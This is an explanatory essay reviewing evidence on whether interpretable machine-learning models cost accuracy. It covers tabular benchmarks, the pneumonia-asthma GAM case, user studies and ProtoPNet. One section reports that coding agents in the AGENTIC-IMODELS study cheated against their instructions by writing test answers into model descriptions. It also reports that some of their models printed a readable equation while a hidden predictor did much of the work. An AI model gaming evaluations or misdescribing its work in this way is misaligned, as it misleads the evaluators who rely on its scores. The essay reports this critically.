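On the concrete data, EBM's error is only 4% higher than LightGBM's and about half that of linear regression. Single-feature curves and pairwise interactions could capture most of what the linear model missed. On the aerofoil data, which come from tests of wing sections, EBM's error is a third higher than LightGBM's and 80% higher than TabPFN's. The data have only five features, including air speed and wing angle, and there is good physical reason to expect them to act jointly. On the diamond data, which cover the prices of 53,940 diamonds, EBM's typical error is $612, compared with $519 for LightGBM.

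Even the choice to allow pair terms can change which model performs better. An earlier study found that the neural GAM could beat EBM, but Billa and colleagues found the reverse. They attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which did not allow EBM any pair terms.

This kind of failure is specific to additive models, and another interpretable model may not share it. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever an odd number of its three switches are on, and each switch is independently on half the time. Knowing the positions of any two switches doesn't help predict the alarm, so a GAM with pair terms, fitted in the usual way, would give every case a 50% chance. A decision tree with eight leaves would get every case right and be easy to read. When EBM loses badly to boosted trees, a small tree or a formula may be worth trying before giving up on interpretable models.

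Interpretable models tend to lose less accuracy when the data are noisy. On credit card default, no model in the benchmark had an AUC above 0.788, and EBM had 0.784. The features leave so much about a borrower's future unknown that a more flexible model has little more to learn from them. In the airline and aerofoil data, by contrast, outcomes follow closely from the features, so the best models make very few errors and a model that misses part of the pattern does noticeably worse.

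Billa and colleagues' results are a partial exception. They estimated how irregular each dataset was by checking how often neighbouring cases had very different outcomes. More irregular data lowered the scores of nearly all the methods by similar amounts, so the ranking hardly changed. But they compared only interpretable models, and the gaps between models can shrink without changing the ranking.

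Symbolic regression did very well on the smaller datasets but less well on the larger ones, as Dziugaite and colleagues' theory suggests a restricted model would. When Billa and colleagues gave it three times as long to search on ten of the large datasets, its scores barely changed. Its formulas also stayed short however much data it had. They attribute this to a length penalty that was too strict and kept the method from using finer patterns that a large dataset could have supported.

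But a large dataset doesn't guarantee a large loss. EBM was only 0.1 points behind LightGBM with 30,000 credit card customers and 0.9 points behind with 1,000 German borrowers. The loss isn't always small on small datasets, either. Simple models overfit less, but this is less of an advantage against a pretrained network, which also avoids much of the overfitting because it has already learned patterns from other tables and has less to learn from the new records. That may be why TabPFN did so well on the 1,503 aerofoil records, even though the older theory would predict that such a small sample favours simpler models.

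The loss also depends on how small the model has to be. The three-rule list for Broward County matched the accuracy of random forests, but the small tables of points for Kentucky were less accurate than larger interpretable models. The EBMs in the live benchmark are larger still.

An EBM typically has one curve for each feature it uses, plus its pair terms. The concrete data have eight features, so a person can study the whole model in a few minutes. The drug data have 1,024, so an EBM could need about a thousand curves. A chemist who chose the EBM over LightGBM would accept 13% more error and still have a model too large for anyone to read in full.

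## Can understanding a model make it perform better?

Understanding a model can help people find errors in the data that a test score would not reveal, and correcting those errors can make the next model better. The best-known cases come from New York's electrical grid and a study of pneumonia patients. These cases are weaker evidence that the final model must be readable, because a team can also fit a black box to the corrected data.

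### The claim that the trade-off reverses

The comparisons in the previous section all used fixed datasets. Rudin considers this unrealistic because real teams correct the data and fit the model again. If the algorithms differ in accuracy by one point on any version of the data, but each round of corrections gains several points, the team should use whichever algorithm helps it most with the corrections. More interpretability would then lead to more accuracy, and Rudin calls the trade-off "reversed" in such cases.

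Her main example is a project with Con Edison, New York's electricity company. Parts of the grid are up to 140 years old, according to AIhub's *AAAI2022 invited talk Cynthia Rudin on interpretable machine learning* (2022), and worn wiring can cause fires and explosions in manholes. The team used records of past failures to rank Manhattan's manholes by risk. The rankings helped prioritise repairs, as Rudin (2010) reports in *A Process for Predicting Manhole Events in Manhattan*.

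The records included free-text trouble tickets, accounts of cables going back to the 1890s and results from a new inspection programme. Rudin says that when the data was held fixed, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly and exposed false assumptions about how the data was generated. The most accurate models the team found were sparse ones with meaningful features.

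*Report cards for manholes* (Radeva, Rudin and colleagues, 2009) describes how one of the team's tools, which displayed a profile of a single manhole, helped them remove outliers and "falsely predictive" features. In an invented example, workers measure a cable only after a fire. Having a measurement on file would then "predict" fires in the old records, including those held back for testing, but it would be useless for manholes that had not yet caught fire. Removing such a feature could lower the test score and still improve predictions of future fires.

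The story is plausible, but Rudin does not report how much reworking the data helped, and no other team tried to improve the same records with a black box. An engineer could also use a manhole's profile to check a ranking from any kind of model. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from understanding the data rather than the model.

It also matters which models one compares at the end. Suppose a readable model gets 80% of cases right on the original data and a black box gets 81%, and that correcting the data raises these figures to 85% and 86%. A team that found the errors by reading its model would beat a team that used the black box and missed them, by 85% to 81%. But a third team could find the errors with the readable model, then switch to the black box and get 86%. Reading the model would raise that team's accuracy by five points, though the one-point trade-off would remain.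 Rudin's report that sparse models did best on the grid suggests that no such gap remained in that case.

### The model that found asthma protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to help hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

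The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk of death would have been much higher than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that had kept their death rate low.

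The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to correct it. But they worried that the networks might also have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew about. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned from this that pregnancy lowers the risk. They decided to use only models that people could understand, such as logistic regression, even at a lower AUC.

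Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a GAM with pair terms, the same kind of model as the EBM. They also used it to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. These were the AUCs on held-back patients:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
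| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pair terms | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GAM with pair terms had the highest AUC on pneumonia and nearly tied with boosting on the other task. The table has no neural network, but Caruana and colleagues say that neural networks from the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset. That would put those networks roughly level with the best GAM, so there is little sign of a trade-off in AUC.

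The pneumonia model had 56 terms, each of which a doctor could view as a graph. It too had learned that asthma lowers the risk. It had also learned that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lower the risk. The original project had missed these two patterns, which may have the same cause as the asthma one. A doctor could set such a term to zero or redraw its graph. The graph for heart rate showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as 0.

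### Why a test set would miss the problem

Testing the model on held-back patients can't reveal the asthma problem, because those with asthma received the same intensive care as the ones in the training data. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die if treated at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk for them is exactly right on the test set. If a doctor raises that prediction to 20%, the test score will probably fall, but doctors who follow the edited model will keep these patients in hospital.

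More records of the same kind wouldn't help. Caruana (2017) told an audience that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would not be safe to use until an expert could understand and edit it. The hospital needs to know what will happen to patients it sends home, but the records show what happened to patients under the care their doctors chose. Whether editing the model improves its performance therefore depends on how performance is measured. Editing probably lowers the AUC on old records slightly and increases the number of patients who survive, though the AUC can't be used to estimate that increase.

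The hospital could have used the GAM to find the problem, then tried to fix a more accurate black box by deleting the asthma column and retraining. But the records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could partly stand in for asthma, and nobody could easily see whether the black box was using them that way. This difficulty is a better argument for a readable final model than anything in the power-grid case.

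Reading a model has limits too. A graph can make a pattern look suspicious, but deciding whether the pattern is false takes medical knowledge, and a doctor who changes a surprising but true pattern will make the model worse. The model for returns to hospital had 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues showed the six that contributed most for each of three patients. An expert can check a prediction that way, but could easily miss a dangerous term that affects only a few patients.

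### Using a black box to build a simple model

A black box can also help people build a readable model that performs better. In *Simpler is better* (2021), Gosiewska, Kozak and Biecek claim that teams can very often simplify a complex model without losing performance. Gosiewska and Biecek's earlier paper, *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering* (2020), explains their method and tests it on 30 datasets.

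The method starts by training a black-box model, for example on loan records. A program then sets the length of every loan to six months, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other lengths. This gives a curve of average predicted risk against loan length. The program divides loan length into bands where the curve shifts. For categorical features, it merges categories with similar predictions. It then fits a logistic regression to the new features.

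On the German credit data, the new model had an average AUC of 0.77 over ten ways of splitting the data, compared with 0.79 for ordinary logistic regression. In one of those splits, the new model divided loans at 12 and 30 months and used 25 parameters instead of 49. Its AUC on that split was 0.79, the same as the black box and slightly better than the 0.78 of ordinary logistic regression.

Gosiewska and Biecek found no significant loss of AUC across the 30 datasets, but their significance test was poorly suited to detecting one. It doesn't pair the two scores from each dataset, so the large differences between easy and hard datasets hide the smaller differences between models. When the black box was tuned boosted trees, the simplified model was worse on 22 datasets and tied, to two decimal places, on the other 8. The median loss was about one point, but on a dataset of tic-tac-toe positions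 the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.74.

The simplified model was better than ordinary logistic regression on 9 datasets and worse on 15. Some of the gains were large, such as a rise from 0.75 to 0.86 on electricity data, so the method is worth trying.

The boosted trees in this test were also hardly black boxes. Each tree made only one split, so the whole model is a GAM, a sum of one curve per feature. Gosiewska and Biecek measured interpretability as one divided by the number of parameters. By that measure, hundreds of tiny trees are hard to interpret, even though a person could plot them as a few curves.

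### Patterns that nobody can write down

This method handles one feature at a time, so it needs features that mean something by themselves, unlike single pixels. Crook and colleagues argue that some tasks depend on "hidden patterns", complicated combinations of many inputs that no one could turn into a short list of readable features.

Crook and colleagues cite as evidence the history of image and language processing, in which networks that learned their own features overtook systems that used hand-built features or features derived with general methods, such as Fourier transforms, which break a signal into frequencies. This happened even on tasks that people find easy. Anyone can recognise a dog, but nobody has managed to describe one in terms of pixels, and there may be too many useful features to write down. They also point out that language models learned to write coherent text as they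 grew, and they think the larger models had picked up subtle dependencies that are difficult to state simply.

Rudin reportedly doubts that black boxes find real patterns that a readable model couldn't use, and suspects that many hidden patterns are accidents of the training data. The asthma rule was misleading in much this way, but a readable model learned it too. Decades of failed attempts to build a readable image model are much better evidence that it can't be done than one team's failed search, though they don't prove it.

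None of this refutes the claim that understanding improves performance. A team can discover that its network relies on the background of a photograph without writing any features by hand. Crook and colleagues think that heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, are good enough to reveal this. If they are right, a post-hoc explanation can lead to a better model, and the cycle Rudin describes can also benefit models that aren't inherently interpretable.

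### Development time as a third axis

Crook and colleagues also think that Rudin's comparison favours readable models. She assumes that experts will spend a long time refining the features of a readable model but doesn't consider how well the same experts could explain a black box if they spent as long analysing it. A fair comparison would give both approaches the same time, staff and tools.

This is why their revised version of the trade-off adds development time as a third axis, in a sketch that isn't based on data. Each time budget has its own Pareto frontier between performance and explainability, and a longer budget may allow a model that is better on both. They hold expertise and money fixed to keep the sketch simple.

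Time also matters because the old system stays in use while the team builds a new one. Crook and colleagues propose adding up the cost of whatever system is running at each moment, where the cost falls as performance and explainability rise. Suppose the old system costs 10 units a month. A black box would take one month to build and then cost 6 a month, while a readable model would take six months and then cost 4. The black box has the lower total cost over one year (76 units against 84), but the readable model has the lower total over two (132 against 148). If the team can build both at once, it should use the black box for five months and then replace it with the readable model.

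To use this scheme, a team has to score explainability and weight it against performance, but there is no agreed way to do either.

### Could a less accurate model be better for patients?

The ethicist Alex John London argues that preferring simpler medical models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the risk. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and he thinks patients care more about whether something works than why.

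Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a model helps patients only through what doctors do with it. Experts often reject a program's advice after seeing it make even small mistakes, and people are more likely to reject advice from a system they find opaque. Some doctors only want a system to point out suspicious areas for them to examine, so they may value its reasons more than its accuracy.

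An invented example shows how the less accurate model could lead to better decisions. Suppose that a black box is right 90% of the time, a readable model 87%, and doctors on their own 80%. If doctors follow the black box in a random half of cases, they will be right 85% of the time. If they follow the readable model in nine cases out of ten, they will be right 86.3% of the time.

The result depends on those rates, though, and Hatherley and colleagues report no trial that compares patients' outcomes under the two kinds of model. Following a model more often isn't always good either, since a clear explanation might persuade doctors to accept its mistakes. *Shaking up the dogma*, by Grote and Buchholz, cites experiments in which people followed a simple model's predictions more easily but made no better decisions, although few of the participants were experts.

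Hatherley and colleagues are right in their more limited conclusion that better accuracy on a test set doesn't guarantee better health. The pneumonia case supports this conclusion and also reveals a weakness in the comparison with aspirin. Doctors could see whether aspirin relieved their patients' pain, whereas a test on old records shows only how well a model predicts those records. London's demand for evidence is also reasonable, but it applies just as much to black-box models.

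### Settling the trade-off without moral values

Many philosophers think choosing between accuracy and interpretability requires a moral judgement, because either choice can harm someone. Grote and Buchholz argue that a team can sometimes avoid this judgement if it specifies the task and setting well enough. They say a trade-off exists only if nobody can fully achieve both aims at once and the choice is hard because each option is better in some important respect.

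The first condition fails when an interpretable model is as accurate as the best black box, as Rudin claims is true of many problems that use tabular data. It may also fail later, once researchers understand a successful black box well enough to replace it with something simpler. Grote and Buchholz admit that nobody has yet done this with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

Grote and Buchholz also use AlphaFold as an example where choosing between accuracy and interpretability isn't hard. Its users want accurate predictions, which they can test as hypotheses in the laboratory. Since no one is close to understanding how proteins fold, a readable but much less accurate model would be little use for now. Grote and Buchholz conclude that accuracy clearly matters more here, and that scientific reasons are enough to justify the choice.

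This works for AlphaFold because laboratory checks can catch many of its errors before they do harm. It is less convincing in a hospital, where deciding that accuracy matters more than a doctor's ability to check the model is partly a moral judgement. Deciding that two models are equally accurate is also partly a moral judgement. Grote and Buchholz count a readable system for classifying breast lesions as avoiding the trade-off because its accuracy "comes close to the state of the art", but someone still has to decide whether the remaining errors are acceptable. They grant that some cases may have no purely scientific solution. They leave out the large pretrained models behind today's language systems because they think it is unclear what accuracy means for these models.

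## Does the trade-off appear when users are tested on what they understand?

Studies that test users find no consistent trade-off. People can answer some questions about a black box as well as they can about a decision tree or a formula, if they have a good summary of it. But when people choose between models, many give up accuracy for a model they find easier to explain.

### Testing teachers and property workers

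Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested whether people understand interpretable models better than black boxes. They recruited 168 Americans who work in schools for a model that predicts which Portuguese students will fail their final year, and 168 people who work in property for a model that predicts which houses around Seattle will sell for at least $645,000. A school could use the student model to assign tutoring, and a county could use the house model to decide which homes its tax assessors should inspect.

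Each participant worked with one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest. For each model, participants read about its purpose, its inputs and outputs, and the overall importance of each feature. Users of the tree also got its diagram, and users of the linear regression got its formula. For the random forest, some participants also got charts from SHAP, a post-hoc method that splits a single prediction into a contribution from each feature. The others got no further help with the forest.

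Bell and colleagues scored explainability with two tasks and a questionnaire. Participants first looked at a case, either a student or a house, and predicted the model's answer. They then looked at another case, along with the model's answer, and picked the feature that most influenced the model's answers overall. The questionnaire measured how well they thought they understood the model and how confusing they found it.

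On neither task did the black boxes and the interpretable models differ significantly. If the two kinds of model were really equal, chance would produce differences this large about 30% of the time for predicting the answer, and 9% (schools) or 11% (housing) of the time for picking the feature. Participants in both settings found the interpretable models more confusing, and those in the housing study also felt that they understood them less. (In their discussion, Bell and colleagues report no difference on any of the four measures, but their own statistics show these differences in the ratings.)

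These are the results for picking the most important feature in the school study:

| Model | Extra help | Users who picked the right feature |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | none | 60 of 69 (87%) |
| Random forest | SHAP charts | 87 of 91 (96%) |
| Linear regression | formula | 72 of 77 (94%) |
| Decision tree | diagram | 65 of 83 (78%) |

The tree also came last in the housing study. Among its users, 30 chose the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground, and 20 the official grade of the house. With the linear regression, 71 of 84 users chose the grade. Bell and colleagues think many people picked whichever feature was at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch, even though the instructions gave the importance of each feature.

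Averaging the results for the forest with and without SHAP also hid a difference between them. In the housing study, people who had the forest without SHAP were significantly worse at predicting their model's answers than people who had the tree, while people who had the forest with SHAP did best. In the school study, people did best with the forest without SHAP. How explainable the forest was therefore depended on both the setting and whether people had SHAP.

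These tasks don't require much understanding of the model. Users of the plain forest saw a table with darker shading for more important features, so they could read the answer from the table. The tree's users had the same information plus a diagram that could mislead them. The results show that a short summary can be more useful than the full model for answering a question about the summary, but they don't show that anyone understood how the forest worked.

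A teacher can also predict a model's answer without understanding the model, by guessing that a student with poor grades will fail. This works as long as the model agrees with common sense. It would have failed with the pneumonia model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, where a formula or a curve would have helped. Bell and colleagues chose their cases at random, and each person predicted only one answer per model, so the study provides little evidence about unexpected behaviour.

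Their explanation is that too much information confuses people. Participants reported confusion in about a third of the questionnaires, and in the school study confused participants were much worse at predicting the answers, except with the plain forest. That fits their explanation, but people who find such tasks hard might report more confusion and make more mistakes whatever they see.

The best black box was one point more accurate than the best interpretable model in each setting. The gap was larger among the quarter of houses that each model ranked highest, the ones assessors would have time to inspect. There, XGBoost got 85% right and the best interpretable model got 78%. Bell and colleagues conclude that a black box may be both the most accurate and the most explainable model. But participants never saw XGBoost. They saw a random forest, which scored 78% on the same measure, as did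 the tree.

### Showing people more of the same model

Bell and colleagues varied the model and the display together, so it is hard to tell which affected the answers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied them separately in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions.

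People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict, so the model did well on simulatability. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely. Seeing the weights made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

A team that chose its display by testing simulatability could therefore end up with users who catch fewer errors. This doesn't contradict the pneumonia case, because experts there studied the model at length before anyone used it, rather than glancing at its weights while pricing an apartment.

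Complete information doesn't guarantee understanding either. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants drew more accurate conclusions from charts of feature importance, and from plots of which inputs lead to which answer, than from the model's full structure or from counterfactuals, which describe how an input would have to change for the answer to change. Seeing the full structure first didn't help them with the later explanations.

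How useful an explanation is also depends on the reader. Nalepa (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, reports interviews with 39 people from three groups that differed in their knowledge of data science, visualisation and mushrooms. They were asked about explanations of a model that separates edible mushrooms from inedible ones. The study concludes that existing methods have clear limits and that explanations should be designed around what each group needs to know.

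### Which model people choose

In Herm and colleagues' *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!* (2022), users judged five common types of model on two datasets. They perceived a much less gradual trade-off than the textbook curve, in which explainability falls steadily as models become more accurate. The trade-off also varied with the situation, for instance with the complexity of the data.

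Hammann and Wouters (2025), in *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, did find the expected pattern. Their participants were 40 cost experts at a German carmaker, who estimate how much a design change will add to the cost of a car. The experts read descriptions of three models, watched short demonstrations and saw how accurate each model had been on the company's data. They then chose a model for each of 16 scenarios.

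| Model | Average error (normalised) | Rated explainability, out of 7 | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based reasoning, which compares similar past products | 13.84 | 6.69 | 27% |
| Linear regression | 10.96 | 6.08 | 47% |
| Boosted ensemble | 8.77 | 2.67 | 26% |

In about three quarters of the choices, the experts passed over the most accurate model, which they found opaque. Choosing linear regression meant accepting 25% more error than with the boosted ensemble. Yet the experts rated explainability only slightly more important than accuracy, averaging 5.68 on a scale from 1 (accuracy) to 10 (explainability).

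The experts also valued explainability more in some scenarios than in others. They rated it about 0.9 points more important on the ten-point scale when the estimated cost was 20% over its target rather than 5%. The increase was similar when the project was early in development rather than late, and about 0.4 points when the project was unpredictable. Hammann and Wouters expected this because cost experts have to defend their estimates to development teams and managers. If a car is far over budget, people will want to know which assumptions are responsible, and they can't learn that from an accurate total.

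This is good evidence of what experienced people choose when they face a trade-off, but weak evidence that the trade-off is necessary. Hammann and Wouters picked three models that they expected to range from explainable but inaccurate to accurate but opaque. They didn't offer a GAM, which might have given the experts most of the accuracy of the best model in a form they could defend. They also had the experts rate how explainable the models were, but didn't test whether the experts understood them.

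Pan, Wang and Hara (*Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, 2020) asked more directly how much accuracy people would give up for a readable rule. They surveyed 154 people, mostly students of computer science and business, and discarded ten responses that failed a check. Each question offered a readable rule and a black box for the same prediction, and gave the estimated accuracy of both. About 80% of respondents would take the rule if it lost up to 4% of the black box's accuracy. When the loss reached 5%, about another 20% of respondents switched to the black box. At least 30% still chose the rule when it lost 25%.

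These losses are relative to the black box's accuracy. If the black box is right 80% of the time, a 4% loss brings the rule down to 76.8%, and a 25% loss brings it down to 60%. The 4% loss raises the share of mistakes from 20% to 23.2%, or by 16%, so it may be closer to what the cost experts accepted than the percentages suggest. The sudden drop between 4% and 5% is probably not a real threshold, since the survey had only 18 questions and the rules differed. Nobody checked whether respondents understood the rules, and respondents had nothing to lose by picking a bad one.

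The survey was part of a proposal to let users make this choice case by case. Pan and colleagues pair a black box with a list of rules, and the user can take either answer. One list, which predicts juvenile delinquency, shows why this could help:

| Rule | Share of cases covered | Accuracy of the rule | Accuracy of the black box on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% |
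| 3 | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% |

Using the rules for everyone would lower overall accuracy by about 1.1 points, and nearly half of that loss would come from the 2.6% of cases under the last rule. For most children, using the readable rule does not reduce accuracy. A single accuracy figure for each model would not show how unevenly the loss is distributed.

### When a language model takes the test

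User studies are slow and expensive, so it is hard to test hundreds of models with them. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the human participants with a language model. They wanted to build better tools for AI agents that analyse data, and they defined interpretability as how well such an agent can understand a model from its printed description.

A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, starts with a file that defines a model for predicting quantities from tables. It edits the file, and an evaluation program scores the new model's predictions on 65 datasets. The language model GPT-4o then answers questions about the new model after reading only its description. The agent receives scores for both the predictions and the answers, then tries another idea, repeating the cycle dozens of times.

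For the questions, the program fits the model to artificial data with a known pattern, such as *y* = 3*a* + 2*b* plus noise, with a third feature *c* that has no effect. A linear model might then print

*y* = 2.98*a* + 1.97*b* + 0.03*c* + 0.01

One question could be what the model predicts when *a* is 2 and the other features are 0, and the answer is 5.97. Other questions cover which features matter, how the prediction changes when an input changes, or which input would produce a given output. The agents worked with 43 of the 200 tests, and Singh and colleagues held out the other 157.

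They compared 467 models written by agents with 16 established ones. They ranked all of them by error on each dataset, averaged the ranks and scaled them so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. The established models showed a clear trade-off, and many of the new ones improved on it:

| Model | Average rank | Held-back tests passed | Predictor missing from the printed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (established) | 0.16 | 17% | the network itself |
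| HingeEBM | 0.19 | 71% | an EBM |
| HybridGAM | 0.29 | 68% | a random forest |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline | 0.36 | 80% | boosted trees |
| SparseSignedBasisPursuit | 0.48 | 76% | none mentioned |
| HingeGAM | 0.49 | 78% | none mentioned |
| Linear regression (established) | 0.60 or worse | 69% | none |

HingeEBM appears to predict almost as well as TabPFN and to be as easy to understand as a linear regression. On 16 new datasets, models from one of the runs still beat the established models on the two scores combined.

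### Recited answers and hidden predictors

Some agents cheated by writing the test answers into a model's description, which their instructions told them not to do. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did this most often when run at its highest effort setting. These models did well on the 43 original tests, which the agents could see, and much worse on the 157 held-back tests. Singh and colleagues removed the models with suspiciously low held-back scores and found a correlation of 0.65 between the two scores for the rest. Because of that removal, the correlation makes the original tests look more reliable than they were.

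Held-back questions can expose recited answers, but they are less effective at showing that a description leaves out part of the model. For example, HingeEBM prints a simple linear equation, but if that equation misses enough of the pattern in the data, an EBM omitted from the description corrects the equation's predictions. At least four of the ten models that Singh and colleagues highlight combine a readable description with a hidden predictor in this way.

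Their own example shows how misleading this can be. They fitted HingeEBM to data in which one feature has a slope of 1.5 above zero but only 0.3 below it. The description gives a single slope of 1.54, so a reader would calculate an effect of about −3.1 when the feature is −2. The true effect is −0.6, and the hidden EBM is there to supply the difference. The printed equation therefore looks like the model itself but is an unfaithful post-hoc explanation of it.

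The tests can miss this because many of them use simple artificial data, where the hidden predictor, an EBM, has little to correct. The EBM can correct much more on the 65 datasets that determine the accuracy score. A model can therefore get its interpretability score mainly from the equation and its accuracy score partly from the EBM, so its point on the chart doesn't describe any single readable model.

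Five of the ten highlighted models have no hidden second predictor in their published summaries, though some simplify the curves they print. These five pass 71% to 78% of the held-back tests, with average ranks from 0.48 to 0.62. In most cases they still beat linear regression on both measures, so the agents found some real improvements. But they are far less accurate than HingeEBM, which suggests that the most impressive gains came largely from the hidden predictors.

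The new models were still useful to other AI agents. Singh and colleagues gave ten of them to four data-analysis agents and had GPT-4o grade the agents' analyses of 13 datasets against the work of human experts. Average grades rose by 8% for the strongest agent and 73% for the weakest. Pointing the agents to existing packages of interpretable models made little difference.

### Can a language model stand in for a person?

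No people took these tests, and Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well the scores reflect what a person would understand. They also tried GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 as readers. The scores had correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 with those from GPT-4o, so mostly the same models scored as easier to understand. But the scores themselves changed a lot. With GPT-5.4 as the reader, HingeEBM passed only 50% of the tests, and the ordinary EBM passed almost none. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the description lacked the necessary information, while GPT-4o sometimes guessed correctly.

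Agreement between language models is weak evidence about people, who read differently. An EBM's makers expect people to view its curves as graphs, but the language models get long tables of numbers. A language model can also apply a formula with eight decimal weights to a new case in seconds, which most people would find tedious without a calculator. GPT-4o did better with linear regression than with any other established model. In Bell and colleagues' housing study, however, people were significantly worse at predicting the linear regression's answers than the tree's. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but the results are a reason to expect people and language models to rank some models differently.

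Researchers could check this by giving people the same questions about a few dozen of the models and comparing the two rankings. The questions would need to cover cases where a model's printed description differs from its predictions, because a person and a language model could both answer all the other questions correctly while misunderstanding the model in the same way.

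## Does interpretability cost accuracy in image recognition?

Image networks built to be interpretable usually lose at most a few percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary networks of the same design. But people can read only their last steps, and some of the accuracy may depend on information those steps don't show. Studies of ordinary networks disagree about whether more accurate ones are easier to understand, largely because the studies measured different things.

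### Why a small model doesn't help

A short rule list about defendants is easy to understand because each rule uses a meaningful feature, such as age. The individual numbers that make up a photograph have no such meaning. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, consists of 150,528 numbers, each giving the amount of red, green or blue at one point. A decision tree could test whether the red value in row 80, column 112 is above 130. Anyone could check this, but the result would mean nothing by itself, because if a bird in the picture had moved its head, a different part of it would be at that point. In Lipton's terms, a small tree of this kind is simulatable but not decomposable.

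Counting leaves or weights is therefore of little use for images. Instead, researchers have built networks with a step near the end that people can read, or measured what individual units in ordinary networks respond to.

### Comparing a bird with examples

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes ProtoPNet, which identifies a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of birds in the training photographs. Rudin helped design ProtoPNet.

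The first stage is a convolutional network, which applies the same learned pattern detectors all over the picture. It divides the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid and describes each cell with 128 to 512 numbers. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each of 200 species. Each prototype is a description of the same kind, taken from one cell of a training photograph. For every prototype, the network finds the most similar of the 49 cells and calculates

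similarity = log((d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the two descriptions and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.5 against a prototype of that species' head, and the wing scored 4.4 against a prototype of its wing. A user can look at both pairs of patches and their scores.

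Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each photograph has a cell close to a prototype of its own species and no cell close to a prototype of another. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a photograph of that species, which gives users a picture to look at. Chen and colleagues prove that the replacement doesn't change confident predictions if the prototypes move only slightly. The third adjusts the final weights and pushes most of the negative ones towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning such as "it looks like a sparrow, so it isn't a woodpecker".

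Chen and colleagues trained ordinary versions of six networks on the same cropped photographs for comparison:

| Underlying network | Ordinary version | ProtoPNet | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

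ProtoPNet gained accuracy only with the two weakest networks. The best ordinary network beat the best ProtoPNet by 2.1 percentage points, so the ProtoPNet made about 12% more mistakes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, calls ProtoPNet's accuracy comparable to that of black boxes, which is fair if a loss of this size doesn't matter for the task.

Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best models of the time. But combining three ordinary networks would probably also beat using a single one, and the combined ProtoPNet has 6,000 prototypes. The gap was wider on uncropped photographs, where three combined ProtoPNets got 80.8% and the best competitor listed got 86.5%.

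ProtoPNet's own accuracy figures may be slightly too high. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) reports that the original code used accuracy on the test photographs in a way that influenced training, and that neither ProtoPNet nor the later versions the paper examined used a separate validation set.

Chen and colleagues counted ProtoPNet as interpretable because of the form of its reasoning, which resembles how a birdwatcher might explain an identification. They didn't measure interpretability. They considered scoring the model's units against labelled concepts, but the existing labels were not detailed enough for bird species.

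A user can follow the reasoning from the similarity scores onwards, but not how the network computed them. Two heads might be similar in colour, in shape or in the light falling on them, and a user can't tell which from a score of 6.5. The convolutional layers that compute the scores are as hard to interpret as those of any other network.

### Naming the parts

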